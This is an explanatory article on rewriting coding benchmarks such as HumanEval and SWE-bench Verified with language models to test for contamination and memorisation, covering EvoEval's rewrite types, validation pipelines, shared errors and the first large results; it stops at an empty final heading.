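# Rewriting coding benchmarks with language models to test for overfitting and contamination

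## Coding benchmarks, contamination and the idea of rewriting problems

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with automatic tests. Researchers give the problems to a language model, run the programs it writes and report the share that pass. That share stops measuring programming skill once the problems are in the model's training data, since the model can then repeat an answer instead of working one out. One response is to rewrite the benchmark. A second language model, the generator, turns each problem (the seed problem) into a new one (the variant), and researchers compare the tested model's scores on the two sets. The comparison is hard to interpret because a lower score on the variants can come from seed problems in the training data, but also from variants that are harder, faulty or just worded differently.

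### One problem and its score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that is now a common source of problems to rewrite. The team, mostly at OpenAI, wrote the problems by hand because their model, Codex, had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained public solutions to many older exercises.

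Problem 11, in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, has four parts:

- a signature, `string_xor(a: str, b: str) -> str`, which fixes the function's name, inputs and output;
- a description in English, which asks for the XOR of two strings of 0s and 1s (a string with a 1 wherever the inputs differ) and gives one example: `010` and `110` yield `100`;
- a reference solution, the program that the benchmark's makers take as correct, which compares the strings position by position;
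- three tests, one of which requires that `111000` and `101010` yield `010010`.

The tested model gets the signature and the description. The prompt leaves out the reference solution and the tests, but anyone can download all four parts.

A program counts as correct if it passes every test. Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing the program's text with the reference solution, because many correct programs look nothing like the reference. By their count, each problem has only 7.7 tests on average, so some wrong programs pass. *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports about 775 tests per problem for HumanEval+, a later edition of the same problems.

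Models usually answer with some randomness, so a single run is a noisy measure. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n programs for each problem (200 in their case), counted the c that passed, and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. Suppose a model writes n = 5 programs for a problem and c = 2 of them pass. Three of the ten possible pairs consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If the model fails all five attempts at a second problem, that problem contributes 0, and the average over the two is 0.35. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.64 for the first problem and is too low on average when k is above 1. For k = 1 the original formula reduces to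 c/n, so pass@1 for the first problem is 0.4. Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on one attempt, is the usual measure in work on rewritten benchmarks.

### The seed benchmarks in 2026

MBPP, from Google Research, resembles HumanEval. Luo and colleagues count 500 test problems with three tests each, and CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark scores, rates them simpler than HumanEval's. BigCodeBench is closer to everyday programming because it asks for functions that call existing software libraries. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered 612 problems for LiveCodeBench from contests on the sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded each problem's date.

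SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the set-up. The tested model receives a bug report or a request from one of 12 Python projects, along with the project's code from before the repair, and must change the code. The change passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do.

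Most of these benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them. Jain and colleagues already listed HumanEval and MBPP as saturated in 2025, and CodeSOTA puts the top HumanEval scores of 2026 at about 99%. Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, so a model at 99% and a model at 97% differ by three or four problems. *BenchEvolver* (2026), a paper on making saturated problems harder, reports that frontier models pass more than 99% of the easy problems on LiveCodeBench. On the leaderboard in *LiveCodeBench* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, Claude Fable 5.1 led overall in September 2026 with 90.52%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%. Vals AI no longer runs either benchmark on new models.

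### Contamination, overfitting and memorisation

A benchmark can saturate because models have become good at programming, or for three less flattering reasons that people often confuse with one another.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or solutions, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. To look for it in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a task from the web framework Django, exactly reproduced the new regular expression for valid usernames.

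A model overfits a benchmark when its skill is tuned to that benchmark's problems or style and does not carry over to similar ones. This can happen even if none of the benchmark's problems leaked. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60 on HumanEval+ but 26 on the easy part of LiveCodeBench. It outranked Command R+, a model about a hundred times its size, on HumanEval+ but fell far behind it on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench's contest problems differ from HumanEval's, so some gap might be natural, but closed models and models without fine-tuning scored about the same on both. The gap appeared mainly in openly available models that developers had fine-tuned, which suggests that the fine-tuning data caused it.

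Memorisation means that a model answers by reproducing a learned solution instead of working one out from the problem as stated. In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022) gave Codex a well-known exercise, to compute the sum of the elements of a set, and Codex solved it. When they changed "sum" to "product", Codex still returned the program for the sum.

A model whose training data contained a benchmark problem may have memorised the solution, but it may also be able to solve the problem itself. A pass rate does not distinguish between these cases. For example, a `string_xor` program that a model copies from memory may be identical to one that it works out, and both pass the same three tests.

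Even a very high score on SWE-bench Verified is hard to interpret. Engineers working for OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. They judged that 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. Yet Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have recalled the original repairs or been good at guessing the names a project's maintainers would choose, or the audit may have been too harsh. OpenAI favours the first explanation for its own earlier models, because it found signs that exposure to the tasks during training helps a model pass underspecified tests. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026,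 when the best score was 80.9%.

### From hand-made changes to Evol-Instruct

If the score on the original problem is uninformative, researchers can change the problem. Karmakar and colleagues did this with 115 Python exercises from HackerRank, a programming practice site. Codex solved 111 of the originals without any worked examples in the prompt. In 100 exercises, the researchers removed the rules for input and output formats, and Codex still matched the original format in 84. It could have inferred the format, because exercises on one site tend to share conventions. Shared conventions are a weaker explanation for the next result. In 88 exercises, the researchers kept only the first sentence, which did not state the task, and Codex still wrote the complete accepted solution to 33. For example, given only a sentence about a Dr. John Wesley who has a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes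 and names, it wrote the program for calculating the average mark that the missing text had asked for.

The researchers then tested Codex on changed exercises, the direct precursors of today's variants. They found 20 problems in which they could easily swap the objective, for example from a sum to a product. Codex failed 17 of the new versions, often by giving the solution to the original problem. A product is no harder to program than a sum, so added difficulty is a poor explanation for the failures. However, the sample was small and limited to problems that were easy to change.

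Karmakar and colleagues proposed templates for doing this systematically. A template is a problem statement with marked slots, each of which can take several values. One template asks for a function that doubles every character of one kind and triples every character of another. Each kind is a slot that might hold "letter", "number" or "question mark". Writing tests for every combination would take too long, so a single correct program with the same slots produces the expected outputs. One statement can yield up to 250 variants, and the success rate for each value shows which values cause trouble.

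Some of the templates came from HumanEval, and their results are hard to interpret. On problem 11, Codex handled XOR but failed when the operation became NAND, XNOR or XAND. OpenAI had kept HumanEval out of Codex's training data, so a leaked solution is an unlikely cause. Codex may have seen fewer examples of the rarer operations in training. In a version of Fizz Buzz, a standard interview exercise about divisibility, Codex sometimes read "twenty-three" as a subtraction, an error caused by the wording rather than by memorization.

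A person has to write every template and choose every value. *WizardLM* (Xu et al., 2023) removed this labour with Evol-Instruct, a procedure for making training data in which a language model rewrites instructions into harder or different ones. Xu and colleagues began with 52,000 instructions and ran four rounds, picking one of six prompts at random for every instruction in each round. With five of the prompts, the model makes the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more steps of reasoning, or complicating the input. With the sixth, it writes a new and rarer instruction in the same domain. Each rewrite is meant to be only "a bit harder", and the prompts cap the added text at 10 to 20 words. After four rounds the team had 250,000 instructions, with answers from ChatGPT, which had also done the rewriting.

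Luo and colleagues adapted the procedure to code. Their prompt asks for a slightly more difficult programming question by one of five methods:

- add a constraint;
- replace a common requirement with a rarer one;
- add reasoning steps;
- supply a piece of wrong code to mislead;
- demand better running time or memory use.

"WizardCoder: Empowering Code Large Language Models with Evol-Instruct" expanded about 20,000 exercises to 78,000 and fine-tuned the open model StarCoder on them, which raised its HumanEval pass@1 from 33.6% to 57.3%.

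The first three of those methods reappear almost unchanged in EvoEval, a benchmark that Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) built by rewriting HumanEval and presented in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* Fine-tuning a model on evolved exercises trains it on the kind of change that an evolved benchmark contains, so a good score on the variants may itself partly reflect overfitting.

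Errors are also less harmful in training data than in a benchmark. Evol-Instruct discards a rewrite if it adds no information, if the answer is short and contains "sorry", if the answer is only punctuation and filler words, or if phrases from the prompt leak into the new instruction. None of these filters checks that the answer is right. Some wrong answers may do little harm in a training set of 250,000 items, but a wrong reference solution in a benchmark marks correct programs as failures, so the benchmark's error is counted as the tested model's.

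### What the comparison is for

The basic method is to keep the model fixed and change the problems. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 seed problems and 60 of the 100 variants made from them. If the variants are sound, clear and no harder than the seeds, the gap of 30 percentage points shows how much the first score depended on those exact problems. The comparison must use the same 100 seeds, because the full benchmark includes problems that the generator never rewrote.

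A rewrite that preserves a problem's meaning, such as a wordier description of `string_xor`, leaves the reference solution and tests correct. It takes little work and keeps the programming about as hard as before, but a model can still pass by reproducing a memorised solution. A rewrite that changes the meaning, such as replacing XOR with NAND, needs a new solution and new tests. The memorised program now fails, but an attempt that doesn't rely on memory may also fail because the task is different.

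People rewrite benchmarks for three purposes, each of which calls for a different design. To detect contamination, they need variants as hard as the originals, so that a drop in score can be taken as evidence of it. To make a saturated benchmark difficult again, as with LiveCodeBench-Plus, they select variants because models fail them, so the resulting drop is not evidence of a leak. The third purpose is to test more kinds of skill. Xia and colleagues argue that HumanEval's small, self-contained problems leave out much of programming, and some of their variants supply helper functions for the model to use or combine ideas from two problems. A low score on these variants may reveal a gap in ability unrelated to the seed problem.

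The main alternative to rewriting is to collect problems that appeared after the model's training ended. LiveCodeBench does this with programs that copy new contest problems from the web. For each model, Jain and colleagues count only problems dated after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not published a cutoff, and use the older problems to detect contamination. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September 2023, the month of its release. Other models' scores dropped at other dates, close to their own cutoffs or releases, so a sudden rise in LeetCode's difficulty is an unlikely cause. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level. SWE-rebench applies the same idea to repairs in software projects.

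Fresh problems take time to collect, and small sets of them give imprecise scores. A two-month window holds about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Some projects also need scarce experts, such as the programming Olympiad medallists who annotate every problem in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. Problems also stop being fresh as newer models are trained. The test window in Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* runs from August 2024 to May 2025, which gives no protection against contamination in a model whose training data reach into 2026. Recent problems are not necessarily hard either, and LiveCodeBench saturated despite its fresh problems.

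## Writing the rewrite prompts and checking the new problems

A language model can write a new programming problem in seconds, but checking that its description, reference solution and tests all fit the same task takes longer. EvoEval is a useful example to follow in detail because Xia and colleagues published their prompts and scoring rules. They used GPT-4 to rewrite problems from HumanEval. Five types of rewrite (Difficult, Creative, Subtle, Combine and Tool Use) change a problem's meaning, and each produced 100 variants. The other two, Verbose and Concise, only reword the problem, and each covers all 164 HumanEval problems, which brings the total to 828 variants.

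### Seven prompts and one seed problem

Problem 64 of HumanEval is a good seed to follow through the prompts. Artificial Analysis' *HumanEval Question 64* reproduces it with its solution. The task is to write a function, `vowels_count`, that counts the vowels in a word. The letters a, e, i, o and u always count, but y counts only at the end of the word. In the description's two examples, `abcde` yields 2 and `ACEDY` yields 3, so capital letters count too.

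Each prompt contains the seed but no example rewrite. For a Difficult variant, GPT-4 must make the problem harder by adding requirements (about ten extra words), replacing a common requirement with a rarer one, or adding reasoning steps. For example, GPT-4 gave `vowels_count` an optional second input, a list of custom vowels, so the program must work with or without it.

The Creative prompt is much looser. It asks for an interesting, fun problem that avoids common programming concepts. GPT-4 turned `vowels_count` into `create_alias`, which disguises a name by replacing each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant. The new task involves no counting, so failing it is weak evidence about how a model solved the seed.

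For a Subtle variant, GPT-4 makes one minor change to the seed problem. It can add a requirement, reverse one (such as "maximum" to "minimum"), swap one for something similar, or replace a constant. In the Subtle version of `vowels_count`, only lowercase vowels count, so the right answer for `ACEDY` changes from 3 to 0. A program memorised from the seed still returns 3. A correct program and the memorised one both return 2 for `abcde`, so testing on that input would not reveal the memorisation.

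Combine merges two seeds. Its prompt forbids returning the two old answers side by side or taking inputs that have no effect on the result. Xia and colleagues paired only seeds whose inputs have the same types, so that the merger would make sense. One example merges `vowels_count` with `bf`, which lists the planets whose orbits lie between those of two given planets. The new function counts the vowels in those planets' names. Its description still contains a clause from `bf` about sorting by distance from the sun, which cannot affect a count but might lead a model to return a list. Other mergers are logical but contrived, such as one in which a teacher gives a student a grade only if the student's name and the course title contain the same characters.

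A Tool Use variant has a main problem and one or more helper functions, which come with complete code. The helpers do simple parsing or checking. Solving the main problem must take more than calling the helpers, and its description must not mention them. GPT-4 turned the vowel seed into a problem that requires counting how often each vowel occurs, with a helper, `check_vowel`, to recognise vowels. The prompt also told GPT-4 to avoid string problems, but this is one, and so is another published variant, which extracts passport numbers from text. Anyone building such a test should therefore check whether the generator followed the instructions, even when the new problem looks sound.

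The Verbose and Concise prompts are instructions to lengthen or shorten a description while keeping its meaning, function name, input names and examples. The finished sets follow these instructions less strictly. According to EvoEval's code repository, Verbose descriptions can include extra hints, and Concise ones can leave out simple examples. One seed problem is to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. Its Verbose variant lists the two-digit cases, so a solver can check a formula against them. Rewording like this can make the correct program easier to find without changing it.

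| Rewrite | What stays the same | What changes | What a lower score could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Most of the description | Extra or rarer requirements, more steps | The task is harder, or a memorised solution no longer fits |
| Creative | A few ideas from the seed | The story, the task and the solution | The model is weak on unusual problems, or the story is unclear |
| Subtle | Most of the wording, the test inputs and the rough difficulty | One requirement or constant | The model repeated a memorised solution, missed the change or found it unclear |
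| Combine | Ideas from two seeds | One task that needs both | The model struggles to combine ideas, or GPT-4 added further logic |
| Tool Use | A few ideas from the seed | A new main task, with helper functions | The model makes poor use of the helpers, or the main task is harder |
| Verbose | The task, names, solution and tests | Longer wording, sometimes with hints | The model is sensitive to wording or overfitted to the original text |
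| Concise | The task, names, solution and tests | Shorter wording, sometimes with fewer examples | The same as for Verbose, or useful information is missing |

Xia and colleagues built extra sets to distinguish between some of these explanations. One contains the Tool Use problems without the helper functions, so the difference between a model's scores with and without the helpers measures how much it gains from them. Another set, of 1,074 problems, joins pairs of HumanEval functions so that the output of one becomes the input of the other. In one problem, for example, the program adds two numbers and then multiplies the odd digits of the sum. Unlike the Combine variants, these problems add no logic to that of the two seeds. The researchers wrote the connecting phrases by hand.

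### From a draft to a finished problem

For the meaning-changing rewrites, GPT-4's first draft goes through the following steps:

1. GPT-4 writes the variant.
2. GPT-4 writes a solution. It also collects test inputs from the examples in the description, or invents some if there are none.
3. A script runs the solution on these inputs and records the outputs.
4. GPT-4 corrects the examples in the description to match the recorded outputs, or adds examples.
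5. GPT-4 writes a second solution, this time from the corrected description.
6. The script compares the outputs of the two solutions. If they differ, GPT-4 revises the description and the process repeats. If they agree, the description, solution and tests move on.
7. Xia and colleagues read each variant and its solution and correct any remaining faults.
8. A language model adds more tests, using the method of EvalPlus, the project that produced HumanEval+.

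Running the solution in step 3 prevents a common fault, in which an example kept from the original problem contradicts the new rule. In the Subtle version of `vowels_count`, for instance, the old example gives 3 for `ACEDY`, but a correct solution returns 0. GPT-4 can then replace the 3 with 0.

The revision prompt in step 6 contains the problem and instructions to make it coherent, clear and concise and to supply missing imports and examples. It doesn't include the inputs on which the solutions disagreed, so GPT-4 has to find the ambiguity by itself. A builder could easily add those inputs to the prompt.

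After step 8, the variants have far more tests than the original HumanEval problems, averaging 51.8 for Combine, 51.3 for Tool Use, 49.8 for Difficult and 43.1 for Creative. Subtle variants are close enough to their seeds to reuse the old test inputs, about 10 per problem from HumanEval or about 745 from HumanEval+, but their expected outputs must come from the new solution.

Verbose and Concise variants reuse the tests and the solution, along with any faults in them. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of open code models, notes that several HumanEval problems have wrong tests or ambiguous descriptions. Rewording a problem does not fix a wrong test. It may resolve an ambiguity, but the new description may also specify behavior that the old tests reject.

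Xia and colleagues do not report how many variants they had to correct by hand, so we do not know how often the automatic steps produced a description, solution and tests that describe the same task. Anyone who copies the procedure but skips step 7 cannot assume that the result will be as good as EvoEval.

### How EvoEval scores a program

EvoEval stores the test inputs and reference solution for each problem and computes the expected outputs when an evaluation starts. It then runs the tested model's program on the same inputs and compares the results. Adding tests is easy because nobody has to work out the expected outputs by hand, but if the reference solution is wrong, those outputs can be wrong too. The repository also records each variant's seed, so users can limit the comparison to matching seeds.

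Most outputs must match exactly. Xia and colleagues allow a difference of up to 0.000001 between decimal numbers, because two correct programs can round differently. For a dictionary, the scoring program first compares the sizes and then checks every key and value. The researchers wrote separate checkers for problems with several right answers.

A program also fails if it runs too long. The time limit T depends on how long the reference solution takes:

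T = max(1,000 ms, 4 × reference time)

The time limit is one second if the reference solution needs 50 milliseconds, and 1.6 seconds if it needs 400 milliseconds. Because a slow reference solution gives the tested model's program more time, a variant meant to require an efficient program needs an efficient reference solution.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with randomness turned off. Models that only continue text receive the function's first line and its description, while instruction-following models also receive a request to complete the code. Before the tests run, a script removes formatting marks around the program so that a model doesn't fail because of how it presents its answer.

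### When two solutions share a mistake

Step 6 treats agreement between two solutions as a sign that both are right. *UCoder* (2025), a paper on training code models without known answers, states the general assumption that correct programs produce the same outputs, while incorrect ones fail in different ways. Xia and colleagues argue more narrowly that the description changes only slightly between the two solutions, so if the outputs differ, something in it is probably unclear. This is a good reason to investigate disagreement, but it doesn't show that agreement means correctness, because a model can misread a sentence the same way twice.

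The order of the steps makes this more likely. Suppose GPT-4's first solution to the Subtle vowel problem ignores capital A and E but still accepts a capital Y at the end of the word. It returns 1 for `ACEDY` instead of 0. In step 4, GPT-4 writes the 1 into the description as an example. In step 5, it reads this example before writing the second solution, which will probably return 1 as well. The solutions would then agree because the first one's mistake is in the description. It would be safer to ask for the second solution before correcting the examples, or to hide the examples from the model that writes it.

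*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often shared mistakes occur when models do a related task, translating programming problems into formal specifications (precise logical statements of what a program must do). When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.23% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.07% on LiveCodeBench. If the HumanEval+ rate held for ordinary programs, and both solutions were wrong for 20 variants, about five of those variants would pass the agreement check. Writing the two specifications in different formal languages lowered the rates to 21.88% and 5.72%, so changing the language helps only a little on HumanEval's short problems.

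A builder can also take the second solution from a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong options, random choices would agree a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models that had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, so a model from another developer is the better choice for the second solution. However, accurate models also shared more errors with one another, and builders usually want an accurate model. The rates may not apply to code, because a program can be wrong in many more than three ways.

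This leaves a large role for people. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) studied whether programs that models write independently also fail independently. It concluded that manual inspection is still the most reliable way to tell whether two failures have the same cause.

### Faults that survived the human check

People also miss errors in the new problems. Xia and colleagues print five meaning-changing variants along with GPT-4's failed solutions, and two of the variants contain an example that contradicts the description.

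In EvoEval/58, a Difficult variant, the function must return the n longest strings that two lists share, sorted by increasing length. The first example returns `banana`, `date` and `elderberry` in that order, although `date` is the shortest. EvoEval/23, a Tool Use variant, defines a valid passport number as exactly nine letters or digits. One of its examples includes P12345678 and X12345678, which both meet the definition, but the expected output lists only the holder of P12345678.

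These five cases can't be used to estimate EvoEval's fault rate, because they are all failures and faulty problems are more likely to cause failures. GPT-4's programs also had errors, such as handling ties wrongly in EvoEval/58. But no program can satisfy both the description and the examples of these two variants, so a program based on a correct reading may pass or fail depending on whether the reference solution follows the description or the examples. A checker who worked out every example from the description before looking at the solution would have caught both faults.

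The seed problem for EvoEval/3, a Subtle variant, asks whether the balance of a bank account that starts at zero ever falls below zero. GPT-4 replaced zero with one when it wrote the variant, so the new account "starts with one balance" and must not fall below one. When GPT-4 was tested on the variant, its program started from zero and failed. GPT-4 may have reproduced a memorised solution to the seed, which starts from zero, or it may have misread the awkward phrase.

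The examples in EvoEval/3 don't show whether the account starts at zero or one. The transactions 1, 2 and 3 keep the balance at one or more from either starting point, and the transactions 1, 2, −4 and 5 push it below one from either starting point. An example with a single withdrawal of 0 would show the difference, because the balance would be below one only if the account started at zero. When a failure is supposed to count as evidence of memorisation, the description should include an example that the old solution gets wrong. If a model still returns the old solution, the failure is then harder to blame on an unclear description.

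### The generator's advantage

GPT-4 wrote EvoEval's variants and reference solutions and was also one of the tested models. If it misread a variant when writing the reference solution, it may repeat the mistake during the test and pass, while a model that solves the problem as written fails.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this kind of advantage on mathematics and language-understanding questions. They divided each model's score by the average score of seven models on the same benchmark, so a value of 1 means average. They then compared each model's value on human-written benchmarks with its value on benchmarks it had generated. The values were higher on the models' own benchmarks, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average score is 60%, a gain of 0.103 is about six percentage points.

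To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. For example, they kept the human-written questions but used answers from the tested model as the answer key. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Familiar topics and a familiar writing style explained the rest. If the same holds for code, checking the reference solutions should remove more of the advantage than varying the wording. Xia and colleagues checked theirs, so the advantage in EvoEval may be small. GPT-4 has the highest average score in their comparison, about one point ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, which beat it on HumanEval. This is consistent with GPT-4 having an advantage as the generator, but a one-point gap could easily have another cause.

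Style may matter more in other settings. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) studied models that write and judge their own translation tests. A model's advantage on its own tests was large when it had to write the source texts in a language with little training data. Those texts were narrow and repetitive, which probably made them easier for the same model to translate. Short descriptions in English are less likely to create this advantage.

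A generator's advantage can also hide contamination. If a model has memorised many seeds and also generates the variants, memorisation raises its score on the seeds and the generator's advantage raises its score on the variants, so the drop between them looks small. Yuan and colleagues saw a related effect in some models, which did relatively worse on generated benchmarks of any origin. They traced this to contamination of the human-written benchmarks.

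The simplest remedy is to leave the generator out of the comparison or report its score separately. Yuan and colleagues instead use several generators, which reword one another's questions and revise their own answer keys after seeing the others' answers. Benchmarks whose results agree better with the combined results get more weight. This raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

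### Separate judges and human samples

A research team can read 828 variants, but larger sets need another approach. For *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) made 3,651 variants of problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. To create each variant, GPT-5 mini either made the description's wording vaguer, removed one constraint, or added typing and formatting errors. The solutions and tests stayed the same.

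Akli and colleagues had a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, answer two yes-or-no questions about every variant. The first was whether the generator had made the requested change and nothing else, and the second was whether a real developer might write the result. They chose a judge with a different architecture to reduce the risk of shared errors. They revised the generation prompts until the judge answered yes to the first question for at least 85% of the variants of each kind. Three researchers then answered the same questions for a random sample of 100 variants. They agreed with the judge 97% of the time on whether the change was right and 86% of the time on whether the text was natural.

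The judge's approval rate is useful but limited evidence, because it partly reflects the team adjusting the prompts until the judge approved the results. The human sample is a better check, although 100 variants spread over three kinds of change and two benchmarks leave an average of only about 17 for each combination. Quality also varied between combinations, which an average over all variants would hide. For vaguer wording and formatting errors, the judge approved the change in at least 99% of variants. For removed constraints, it approved 89% on HumanEval and 85% on LiveCodeBench, and it rated only 61% of the LiveCodeBench texts as natural.

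The judge also runs no code. It can detect that a rewording has changed the task, but it does not test whether a new reference solution is correct. Meaning-changing rewrites therefore still need the steps that run programs, even when a judge is used.

Even an approved rewording can raise or lower scores. On LiveCodeBench, Akli and colleagues' changes turned failures into passes almost exactly as often as passes into failures. On HumanEval, they produced only 40 gains for every 100 losses. LiveCodeBench's descriptions repeat much of the information in constraints, formats and examples, so a model can recover what the rewrite removed. A net change near zero can hide many individual changes, so a builder should count gains and losses separately.

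Writing several versions of a problem description can reduce the influence of any single wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, had GPT-4o paraphrase each HumanEval description in ten ways without changing its meaning. With other small changes, such as typing errors and renamed variables, they produced 12,834 variants. In their opening example, adding a reminder to avoid the empty string raised the number of correct programs from 3 to 6 out of 10. That increase could be due to chance, given only ten programs per version, or to the information the reminder adds. Wang and colleagues also averaged the absolute changes in score. Random variation between runs would make that average positive even if wording had no effect. To separate the effect of wording from this variation, researchers also need to run the original description several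 times and see how much its score varies.

### What weak tests hide

The checks so far mostly concern faulty problems that reject correct programs. Weak tests cause the opposite error by letting wrong programs pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in SWE-bench Verified, using 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading agents (systems in which a model works through a repair in many steps) at the end of 2025. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place.

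Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in two stages, with GPT-5 as the main model. In the first, they identified the lines of code that the original repair affects, and GPT-5 wrote tests that run those lines. In the second, GPT-5 wrote wrong patches that look plausible and pass the existing tests. The team used the majority of three model judgements to decide whether each patch behaved differently from the correct repair, and GPT-5 then wrote tests to reject those that did.

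One task shows the kind of error that the original tests missed. Part of the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official repair converts the password to text first. The original test tries only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches fail the new test, which tries other kinds of password, such as a number. Whether they should count as wrong is partly a matter of judgement, because the task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention such passwords.

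Stricter tests can thus become unfair. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the new tests required details specific to the official repair. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78%. Without strengthened tests for those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or about 15%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had already found that some original tests check for details missing from the description. A benchmark builder therefore needs to check both that wrong programs fail and that different correct programs pass.

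The researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.46 percentage points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, compared with 14.56 points on SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-5's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks. Tests aimed at lines that had not yet run raised this number only to 198, while tests aimed at plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. Anyone writing tests for a meaning-changing variant can apply this result, because the seed's reference solution is already a plausible wrong program. If that program passes the variant's tests, the tests cannot catch a model that repeats a memorised answer. For the Subtle version of `vowels_count`, this would happen if every test word were lowercase. Running the seed's solution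 on the variant's tests takes almost no effort and reveals this problem.

Tests of unequal strength can also distort the comparison between seeds and variants. Suppose a model passes 85 of 100 seeds with HumanEval's roughly ten tests per problem, but only 79 with the hundreds in HumanEval+. It passes 60 of the 100 Difficult variants, which have about 50 tests each. The drop is 25 percentage points from the HumanEval score, but 19 from the HumanEval+ score. Six of the 25 points come from wrong programs that HumanEval accepted, not from the rewrite. EvoEval's Subtle, Verbose and Concise sets avoid most of this distortion because they use the same test inputs as their seeds.

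## What the first large test of rewritten problems found

In early 2024, Xia and colleagues ran 51 language models on EvoEval, ranging from open models with one to three billion parameters to GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were then among the best available. All of them are now far behind the frontier, so their scores don't reflect what current models can do. The study is still worth reading closely because its headline result, an average drop of 39.4%, combines largely unrelated effects, and the published tables are detailed enough to separate them.

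### How the 39.4% came about

The headline figure of 39.4% is an average relative drop. A model's relative drop is the fall in its score divided by its original score on HumanEval. A model that solves 80% of HumanEval and 48% of the variants loses 32 percentage points, which is a relative drop of 40%. Xia and colleagues averaged the relative drops of all 51 models for each of the five meaning-changing rewrites, and 39.4% is the mean of the five results. The table shows these results next to the scores of GPT-4, which had the best average, and Gemma 2B, which had the worst.

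| Problem set | Mean relative drop, 51 models | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's relative drop | Gemma 2B's score | Gemma 2B's relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | | 82.3% | | 22.0% | |
| Difficult | 58.7% | 52% | 37% | 2% | 91% |
| Creative | 50.2% | 66% | 20% | 6% | 73% |
| Subtle | 5.0% | 76% | 8% | 24% | a rise of 9% |
| Combine | 78.1% | 53% | 36% | 2% | 91% |
| Tool Use | 4.9% | 68% | 17% | 21% | 4% |

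Combine, Difficult and Creative account for 95% of the total drop in scores. These rewrites merge two tasks, add requirements or replace the task with an unusual one, so even a model that had never seen HumanEval would probably score lower on them. The average drop would be 62.3% if EvoEval consisted of these three sets alone, and about 5% if it had only Subtle and Tool Use. It depends too much on the choice of rewrites to be a measure of contamination.

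Relative drops also give weak models a large influence on the mean. On the Difficult set, GPT-4 lost 30 percentage points and Gemma 2B lost 20, but Gemma's relative drop is more than twice as large because its original score was so low. The mean weights all 51 models equally, and many of them were small.

Some of the drop comes from the variants' stricter tests. GPT-4's drop on Difficult is 32% instead of 37% when measured against its HumanEval+ score (76.2%).

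Xia and colleagues also report that the drop ranges from 19.6% for GPT-4 to 47.7% for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. These two figures aren't comparable with the 39.4% mean, because they can be reproduced only by counting HumanEval itself, with a drop of zero, as a sixth set in each model's average. On that basis, the mean would be 32.8%. On the five rewritten sets alone, the range is about 23% to 57%. The Mistral model's large drop is partly due to its 8% score on Tool Use, where the previous version scored 29%. A score that low on one set may have more to do with how the model handled the prompt than with its programming ability.

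### Comparing variants with their own seeds

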